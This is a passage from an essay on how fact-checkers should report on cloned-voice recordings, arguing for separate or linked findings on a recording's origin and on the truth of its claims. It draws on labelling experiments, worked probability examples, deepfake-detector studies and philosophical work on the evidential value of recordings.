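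This seems to be because people assumed software had written the whole headline without human supervision. If listeners make the same assumption about speech, a label on the mayor's approved clone could make them think software had written the announcement as well as generated the voice. "The mayor's words, read by a synthetic voice" would be a better label.

Labels don't always reduce belief. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages changed people's views by about ten percentage points on average, and the labels didn't significantly affect that change or how accurate people found the message. The two studies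 may differ because readers can judge a policy argument for themselves but mostly have to take a headline, or a report that a bridge is closed, on trust.

The wording of a label also matters. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested labels on misleading AI-generated images with 7,579 Americans. Some labels described how the image had been made, and others warned that it could mislead. All of them reduced belief in the accompanying claims, but labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. Because all the images were misleading, the experiments couldn't show how much the labels would reduce belief in a true claim.

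Warning people that a confession is fake may not stop them from believing it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even after a warning that the video was fake, and even when they said they believed the warning. The three experiments had only 673 participants in total, and the framing of the task may have contributed to the result. Still, the result casts doubt on the Oversight Board's view that a label on the Kurdish recording would also deal with the allegation.

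The Board's other worry, about unlabelled copies, has some experimental support. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines but not others. People rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than did a control group that saw no warnings. The study tested warnings about truth, so labels about AI might not have the same effect.

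Listeners can reasonably trust an unlabelled clip a little more if the platform labels most fakes, but they may overestimate how many it finds. Suppose that half of the suspicious clips on a platform are fake, and that the platform labels 10% of the fakes and none of the real clips. An unlabelled clip then has a 47% chance of being fake. A listener who thinks the platform labels 90% of fakes would put the chance at 9%.

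Pennycook and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing label no longer suggested that somebody had checked the headline. It is unknown whether this would work for recordings. None of these five studies used audio alone, and the closest used the confession video, which had sound and pictures.

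## The case for separate verdicts, and the objections

Chun and colleagues would rate the prankster's bridge clip "true" and leave a different system to flag the cloned voice. The rule appears in the limitations section of their paper, where they explain why they don't cover deepfake detection. They call detection an "upstream" problem and want their methods to work whether a person or a model produced the speech. That is a way of dividing up the work, and they don't argue that fact-checkers should publish two findings. Such an argument would probably run like this:

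1. Origin and truth vary independently. People say false things in their own voices, and synthetic voices can state facts.
2. The two questions need different evidence. An analyst looks for traces of synthesis in the sound, while a reporter looks at the bridge.
3. The two checks go wrong for different reasons, and a merged verdict hides which of them failed.
4. Fact-checkers should therefore report both findings.

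Most of this argument is sound, but the step about evidence is too strong as stated, and the conclusion doesn't account for how listeners use a pair of labels.

### Four real cases

Every combination of origin and truth occurs in practice.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Human speech** | Nixon's tape: the president ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI | Joe Rogan's podcast: Covid vaccines are ineffective or harmful |
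| **Synthetic speech** | Andy Warhol's cloned voice in a documentary: these words come from his diaries | The Biden robocall: people who vote in the primary can't vote in November |

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, recounts the Nixon case. For months in 1974, Nixon denied any foreknowledge of the Watergate cover-up. He then had to hand over a June 1972 recording in which he orders the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. The Warhol example comes from UnHerd's *Welcome to Fake Barn Country* (2023), which describes a Netflix series that used an AI-generated version of the artist's voice to read from his diaries.

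The true claims in the table are about what somebody said or wrote, while the false ones are about vaccines and voting rules. Synthetic speech can also state ordinary facts correctly, as navigation apps do. Real cases like the prankster's clip, in which an unauthorised clone announces something true, are harder to find, perhaps because people rarely ask fact-checkers about clips that turn out to be right.

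People can object to an undisclosed clone even when nobody disputes the facts. In 2021 it emerged that a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain contained three lines in an imitation of his voice that viewers couldn't detect. The film drew a lot of criticism, and according to UnHerd, reviewers still don't seem to know which lines were imitated. The Warhol series had a warmer reception, which UnHerd partly attributes to an announcement early in the first episode. A fact-checker who reported only that a film's claims were true would leave out something its viewers evidently wanted to know.

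The four cases show that knowing a recording's origin doesn't settle whether its words are true. But origin may still be evidence about truth, just as a street full of umbrellas is a good sign of rain even though some people carry them on dry days and forget them on wet ones.

### Whether a synthetic voice is evidence of a lie

Somebody who clones the mayor's voice without permission is already deceiving people about who is speaking, and may well be deceiving them about the bridge too. Suppose that half of the clips reaching a fact-checker make false claims, and that 40% of the false clips are synthetic, compared with 20% of the true ones. The odds that a synthetic clip makes a false claim are then:

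$$\frac{P(\text{false} \mid \text{synthetic})}{P(\text{true} \mid \text{synthetic})} = \frac{0.4}{0.2} \times \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 2$$

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%, up from 50% before the checker knew the voice was synthetic. So a clip's origin can be evidence about its truth, and a fact-checker with no other evidence would be wrong to ignore it.

A fact-checker usually has other evidence. Suppose the highways department has a closure record, and such a record is 100 times more likely to exist if the bridge is closed than if it is open. The record raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:2 to 50:1. The table shows how little the synthetic voice matters after that.

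| What the fact-checker knows | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the clip | 50% |
| The speech is human | 57% |
| The speech is synthetic | 33% |
| A detector with 5% errors has flagged the speech | 36% |
| The closure record exists | 99% |
| The closure record exists and the speech is synthetic | 98% |

This calculation assumes that the record doesn't depend on the clip. A notice that a junior official posted after hearing the clip would be much weaker evidence.

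The detector's flag is far stronger evidence about whether the speech is synthetic than about whether the claim is true. If a detector catches 95% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is synthetic by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. In this example, 30% of all the clips are synthetic, and a flag raises the chance that a clip is synthetic to 89%. If the mayor said or approved 90% of the human clips and 10% of the synthetic ones, the flag lowers the chance that the words are the mayor's from 66% to 19%. It lowers the chance that the bridge is closed only from 50% to 36%.

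The answer depends heavily on where the clips come from. In a batch of anonymous "leaks" from the last week of an election campaign, synthetic speech might be 20 times as common among the false clips as among the true ones. A synthetic voice would then leave the claim with a 5% chance of being true, and the closure record would raise that only to 83%. In audiobooks and navigation apps, a synthetic voice would be almost no evidence of whether a claim is true. The evidence should generally get weaker as more honest speakers use cloned voices, unless dishonest use grows just as fast.

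Checking a claim can also change the estimate of whether a clip is synthetic. With the figures above, finding cars on the supposedly closed bridge raises that probability from 30% to 40%. Reporters and analysts already reason this way. In the Kurdish election-rigging case, for example, Meta's advisers treated the stilted conversation as evidence that the recording was fake.

Better fakes could eventually leave analysts with no evidence in the sound. Diamantis and colleagues point out that if a fake were indistinguishable from a real recording, it would differ only in that the event it portrays never happened. Authenticating a recording would then require proof of the event that the recording was supposed to prove. This looks like a serious problem for the idea that the two questions need different evidence.

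But the event in the bridge clip is the mayor speaking, not the bridge closing. If the fake were perfect, reporters would have to find out from witnesses, diaries or the mayor whether the mayor made the announcement. They already use this evidence for the attribution claim, so the question of origin would largely merge with the question of who said it. The camera at the bridge would still show whether the bridge was closed. The step about evidence therefore holds in a weaker form. Truth and origin have different best evidence, and an answer to one is usually weak evidence about the other.

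### What a merged verdict hides

If an origin check is wrong on 5% of clips and a truth check on 2%, and their mistakes are independent, at least one finding will be wrong for 6.9% of clips, but both will be wrong for only 0.1%. If a fact-checker publishes the findings separately, readers still get one correct finding for nearly every clip with a mistake. A single label that says "fake" whenever a clip fails either check would hide that correct finding. If a detector wrongly flagged the mayor's genuine announcement that a bridge was closed, a driver might see the word "fake" and set off for the bridge.

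Separate findings are also easier to correct. If the mayor's office produces the original recording, the fact-checker can withdraw the finding about the voice without rechecking whether the bridge is closed. The bridge may also reopen on Friday, which would make "The Alder Bridge is closed" no longer true without changing anything about the recording's origin. Forensic laboratories gain the same advantage when they report speaker and origin separately, as the Czech study recommended.

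*Fact or Fake* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a fact-checking system for images and captions receives a deepfake detector's verdict. In the basic system, a language model plans a series of searches, using tools for finding web pages and examining the picture. Two more models then generate arguments from the evidence, one as a sceptic and one as a supporter, and a judge model issues the verdict. The hybrid version adds to the evidence a detector's finding that the image is real or fake, with a confidence score.

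| Test set | F1 without the detector | F1 with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| DGM4 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The detector's finding made the system worse on both. On MMFakeBench, the system accepted more false items and rejected more true ones.

Most of the fakes in MMFakeBench have misleading text, and only a minority have altered pictures. When a genuine photograph has a false caption, a detector correctly reports that the picture is real, and a system that reads "real" as "true" treats this as support for the caption. In the worked example above, learning that a recording is human should raise the chance that its claim is true only from 50% to 57%. Such a system gives the finding far too much weight, and a more accurate detector wouldn't fix that.

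The alterations in DGM4 are often small changes to a face, and the detectors missed many of them. Sagar and colleagues describe one failure involving a very realistic face swap. The detector confidently called the image real, and the system stopped examining the picture early. Both debating models cited the detector, and the judge ruled the item real. The evidence about the text was correct as far as it went, so a separate verdict on the text would have been right. Only the verdict on the picture would have been wrong, and a reader could have seen where the error was.

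The study is weaker evidence about voices than about pictures. It included no audio, and MMFakeBench contains few fake images for a detector to find. The test's design also partly dictated the single verdict, since the system cannot call an item real if it confidently judges either the text or the image to be fake. Used alone, the five image detectors had F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.53 on MMFakeBench, but Sagar and colleagues scored them on whether the whole item was fake, which their developers didn't build them to judge. A good audio detector could be more useful where many of the false clips use cloned voices.

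Other developers think a detector's output belongs in the evidence. Sagar and colleagues describe two systems built this way. MAFT turns images, video and speech into text, searches the web for evidence about the claims, and adds the detector's result as another piece of text. MDAM3 combines detectors of AI-generated material with a web search and an explanation. Both designs are reasonable, because the origin of material is evidence about whether its claims are true. But that evidence is hard to weigh correctly, and Sagar and colleagues' results suggest that a language model may give it too much weight when the weighting is left to the model. They advise treating a detector's output as an optional hint.

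### Fact-checking the recording itself

Reiss, Cavia and Hoshen (2023) appear to join the two tasks in *Detecting Deepfakes Without Seeing Any*. Their method, FACTOR, uses "fact checking" to detect deepfakes. They start from the premise that a deepfake usually comes with a claim about itself, such as "this is Barack Obama" or "this sound belongs to this video", and FACTOR tests that claim. For a face, it compares the image with genuine pictures of the named person, using the same cosine measure that speech researchers use to compare voices. A low score suggests that the claim is false and the image therefore fake.

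FACTOR needs no examples of fakes, so it can work on kinds that are new to it. On three collections of face swaps, its AUC was between 0.96 and nearly 1, compared with 0.76 to 0.82 for the best conventional detectors trained on other data. Another test paired real videos with speech cloned by Google's 2018 system. FACTOR compared the lips with the sound and had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method in the comparison.

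None of these facts is about the world outside the recording. Whether the face is Obama's is close to an attribution claim, and whether the sound fits the lips is a question of origin. FACTOR could expose a video of the mayor announcing a bridge closure as fake, but it couldn't show whether the bridge was closed. It is good evidence that origin and attribution overlap, but it doesn't show that a fact-checker should merge either of them with the content claim.

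FACTOR would also be harder to apply to the bridge clip, which has no picture, so only the voices could be compared. The method works only if the generator can't yet reproduce the claimed identity accurately. The login tests on Mandarin speakers showed that this assumption is already doubtful for voices. Reiss and colleagues say their method would need a new evaluation once generators improve enough.

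They also found that fake images scored higher than real ones when a model called CLIP measured how well images matched their captions, because the image generator had trained with CLIP's features. A different model, BLIP2, was slightly better than guessing at telling real images from fake ones, with an AUC of about 0.6, and subtracting CLIP's score from BLIP2's raised that to 0.79. Developers create the same problem when they train voice cloning systems to score well on likeness. An investigator should therefore avoid comparing voices with the same kind of network that the forger's software trained on, though the investigator may not know which one that was.

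### A "true" label on a stolen voice

Even if the two findings are distinct, publishing both could mislead people. A driver who sees "true" beside the prankster's clip may conclude that the mayor made the announcement. The prankster gets an endorsement from fact-checkers, and the mayor has to explain that a clip they rated true is an impersonation.

A forger could exploit this by using an anonymous account to post cloned announcements of real road closures for several months, collecting "true" ratings. Followers would learn to trust the voice, and on election day the account could use it to announce falsely that a polling station had moved. The earlier ratings, though all correct, would have helped make the last clip believable.

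Philosophers have a related worry about beliefs that are true by luck. In a standard thought experiment, a man drives through a district full of fake barns that are only wooden fronts. He happens to look at the only real one and thinks "that's a barn". Many philosophers deny that he knows this, even though he is right, because he would have thought the same about any of the fakes. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* applies this to online video. A belief is "safe" if the person couldn't easily have formed it in the same way and been wrong. As deepfakes become more common, even true beliefs that people form from videos become less safe.

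*Real Fakes* makes the same point more generally, arguing that a fake can interfere with knowledge without preventing true belief. The driver who trusts the prankster's clip is right about the bridge, but only because the prankster happened to pick one that engineers had shut. "True" would be the wrong label for the clip if it meant "you were right to believe this clip".

A fact-checker can answer this objection by giving the driver a reason for the belief that doesn't depend on the clip, as in "the bridge is closed, and here is the traffic camera". The driver's belief is then no longer lucky. The remaining objection is to attaching the word "true" to a recording, where nobody can tell what it refers to, rather than to the truth verdict itself. Repeating the claim in full, as in "It is true that the Alder Bridge is closed", removes most of the ambiguity, but works less well on a phone screen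 with room for one word.

Leaving out the truth verdict would be worse. If a fact-checker said only that the clip was fake, some drivers would head for the closed bridge. The headline experiments suggest this risk is real.

### What a recording is worth

Besides being something to check, a recording can be used to check other people, and philosophers disagree about how much of that use voice cloning will destroy.

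Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. As Diamantis and colleagues explain, a signal carries information about an event if people are more likely to receive it when the event happened than when it didn't. Deepfakes make people more likely to receive the signal when the event didn't happen. Fallis writes about video, but the same argument applies to audio.

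Suppose a recording would have a 50% chance of surfacing if the mayor insulted a colleague. If the mayor didn't, the chance of a convincing forgery might once have been one in 2,000, so a recording would have multiplied the odds that the insult happened by 1,000. If easy cloning raises the chance of a forgery to one in 20, the same recording multiplies those odds by only ten, even if it is genuine. A detector can restore some of the lost evidential value. If a detector that is wrong about 5% of both real and fake clips passes the recording, the two results together multiply the odds by 190.

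Rini argues that recordings do more than supply information. Most of what people know comes from what others tell them, and Rini thinks recordings keep those others honest, as an "epistemic backstop". Sometimes a recording directly exposes a lie. Besides Nixon, Rini cites Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry who in 2018 denied sexually harassing a reporter. The reporter had recorded him on her phone. Fukuda conceded that the voice might sound like his but said he couldn't tell, since he only heard his own voice from inside his body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon had to resign.

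More often, in Rini's view, recordings encourage honesty without anyone playing them, because a public figure who might be on tape has a reason to be careful with the truth. If people stop trusting recordings, they will have to rely on the word of whoever supplied them, and could no longer use a recording to correct someone else's account.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, replies that trust in recordings has always depended on shared practices for making, editing and sharing them, and on penalties for breaking the rules. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who notes that digital editing made photographs easy to fake but didn't destroy trust in them, because professional photographers punish manipulation. People also misused recordings before deepfakes, by cutting them misleadingly or giving them the wrong date. On this view, deepfakes make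 an imperfect source somewhat worse. Habgood-Coote adds that people can check different sources against one another, so they don't have to base everything on one.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) also questions the alarm. Drawing on research into animal signals, it argues that although deepfakes may produce more false positives, the resulting threat to knowledge might still be negligible. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues, more pessimistically, that if people can't dismiss the thought that an authentic video might be fake, the loss of trust will weaken the justification that all videos provide.

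Diamantis and colleagues doubt that professional norms would help in court. Nobody can punish a forgery they can't detect, and most people in a lawsuit aren't professional film-makers and have a strong motive to cheat. The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris, whom they also discuss, suggests relying on recordings from trusted sources, but they note that opponents in a trial have few sources that both sides trust. Rini describes recordings as a check on testimony, and they propose using testimony to check recordings. Courts judged human testimony long before recordings existed, so people who were present can vouch for a recording.

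Which side is right depends on the other evidence available. A driver loses little if nobody trusts anonymous clips about the Alder Bridge, because plenty of people can see the bridge. Apart from the recording, the reporter who accused Fukuda had only her word against his. Rini's worry is strongest in cases like that. In those same cases, someone in Fukuda's position could now say that anyone with a few seconds of his voice could have made the tape.

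Reporting origin separately is also useful when a recording is genuine. Nixon's instruction to interfere with the FBI was an order, so it was neither true nor false. The recording mattered because it showed that Nixon had given the order. A fact-checker who rated only content claims would have had nothing to rate in one of the most consequential recordings in modern American politics.

Habgood-Coote separates whether a recording is accurate from whether anyone has modified it. In that paper, "deepfake" covers any video made with both recording technology and deep learning, even an accurate one. Habgood-Coote accepts that this would include pictures from a camera that uses deep learning to focus. A flag that covered so much would hardly be evidence of deceit, so the more broadly a detector defines "synthetic", the less its flag should affect a verdict on whether a claim is true.

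### Whether anyone was protected

Suppose a city treasurer gets a call in the mayor's cloned voice, asking for an urgent payment to the contractor repairing the bridge. The city does owe the contractor money, but the account number given is the caller's. A fact-check would rate the claim that the city owes the contractor as true, and an origin check would find that the speech is synthetic. Both findings could be correct but arrive an hour after the treasurer has sent the money.

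Ho, Khushu and Raza, in *Detecting Deception, Not Deepfakes*, think that researchers have been asking the wrong question. They call it a category error to treat "did a machine generate this?" as the defining question when the harm comes from the deception. They want synthetic origin to be one signal among several. The others would come from the conversation, on three levels:

- what the speaker is doing with each sentence, such as giving an order, and whether the speaker has the authority to do it
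- whether the conversation as a whole follows normal rules, for example by staying relevant and allowing the listener to check
- how hard the speaker is pressing the listener, for instance by combining authority, urgency and a claim that colleagues have already agreed

The system would turn these into one estimate of deceptive intent and combine it with the detector's estimate of origin. A very high score on one level alone could trigger a warning. A real mayor in a hurry would still sound urgent, but should not object to being called back.

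Ho and colleagues describe their proposal as conceptual, and nobody has yet built the real-time version for voice calls. They expect difficulties with sarcasm and politeness, which break the ordinary rules of conversation without being meant to mislead. Some of their criticism of detectors applies better to pictures than to sound, since it concerns blurred edges around faces, flicker and unnatural blinking. The best audio detectors still do very well on clean clips.

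They also say that software has played no meaningful part in real attacks, and that the fraud succeeded unless a person noticed something odd. The known cases mostly fit this description, including that of the attorney who grew suspicious of a fake Hany Farid. But attacks that software blocks are unlikely to make the news, so the public record probably understates how much detectors help.

In their October 2026 revision of *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza argue more modestly, and more convincingly, that accurate detection doesn't necessarily prevent harm. Even a perfect detector won't help if the listener can't verify the call, ignores the warning or gets it too late. Developers who say that a product prevents fraud should therefore measure how much fraud it prevents.

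Ho and colleagues suggest four ways to measure a defence. The attack prevention rate is the share of attacks that it stops before the victim does what the attacker wants. The benign pass-through rate is the share of legitimate calls that it leaves alone. The other two are the share of its interventions that are correct and how quickly it intervenes, since a warning after 60 seconds is useless if the victim complies within ten.

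A city office might receive 10,000 genuine calls and ten attacks in a year. A defence that stops 80% of the attacks and lets 99% of the genuine calls through would interrupt eight attacks and 100 genuine calls. Even with those high rates, only 7% of the interrupted calls would be attacks, so the treasurer might well start ignoring the defence.

None of this justifies merging the findings that a fact-checker publishes, because a finding is different from a decision. The treasurer only has to decide whether to pay, so it makes sense to combine every available signal. A fact-checker writes for thousands of people who face different decisions. A driver wants to know about the bridge, a voter wants to know whether the mayor is competent, and the mayor's lawyer wants to know who made the clip.

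### One verdict, two verdicts or a link between them

The table compares three ways of reporting on a clip in the mayor's voice. The third adds a sentence on who said the words and how the findings affect each other.

| Clip | One verdict | Origin and truth | Findings with a stated link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prankster's clone; the bridge is closed | Fake | Synthetic; true | A traffic camera shows that the bridge is closed. The mayor did not announce it. |
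| An approved clone; the bridge is closed | Fake or true | Synthetic; true | The bridge is closed. The mayor approved this announcement, which a synthetic voice reads. |
| The mayor's own lie; the bridge is open | False | Human; false | The mayor did say this, but cars are crossing. |
| A cloned confession to bribery | Fake | Synthetic; unproven | The confession is a forgery, so it is no evidence of a bribe. There is no other evidence so far. |

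A single verdict is quick to read, and it is enough for the mayor's lie. For the prankster's clip, it misinforms drivers, or at least makes them more likely to believe something false. For the confession, some people will take "fake" to mean that the mayor is innocent.

Reporting both origin and truth is better, but it has a gap that the rule in Chun and colleagues' paper shares. The prankster's clip and the approved announcement both get the labels "synthetic" and "true", although one is an impersonation and the other is an ordinary message from the mayor's office. No improvement in detectors would separate them, because both are synthetic. Neither label covers the attribution claim, which is more useful to most listeners than the origin. The origin matters mainly because it helps to show who said the words.

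The stated link deals with the objection about evidence. When the truth verdict rests on evidence from a camera, the fact-checker can say that the cloned voice doesn't affect the verdict. When the recording was the only evidence, as with the confession, the fact-checker can say that the claim has lost its support. Readers then don't have to decide for themselves how much a flag should count. The language models in the tests by Sagar and colleagues seem to have done this badly.

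Somebody has to write the sentence, though, and fewer people will read it than would glance at a label. None of the label experiments in the previous section used audio alone, so it is uncertain how listeners would understand the sentence. When a platform has room for only a few words, what it should report first depends on the harm. If drivers are turning back, it should start with "Bridge open, cars crossing." For the offensive remarks in Karen Bass's voice, it should start with whether she made them.

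Separate findings can also be published at different times. A reporter can check the Alder Bridge within half an hour, while an audio laboratory may need days to analyze the recording and still find the result inconclusive. If a fact-checker waited for both findings, drivers would go without information about the bridge. It would be better to report the state of the bridge at once, say that the origin of the voice is unknown, and add who made the announcement when that is known.
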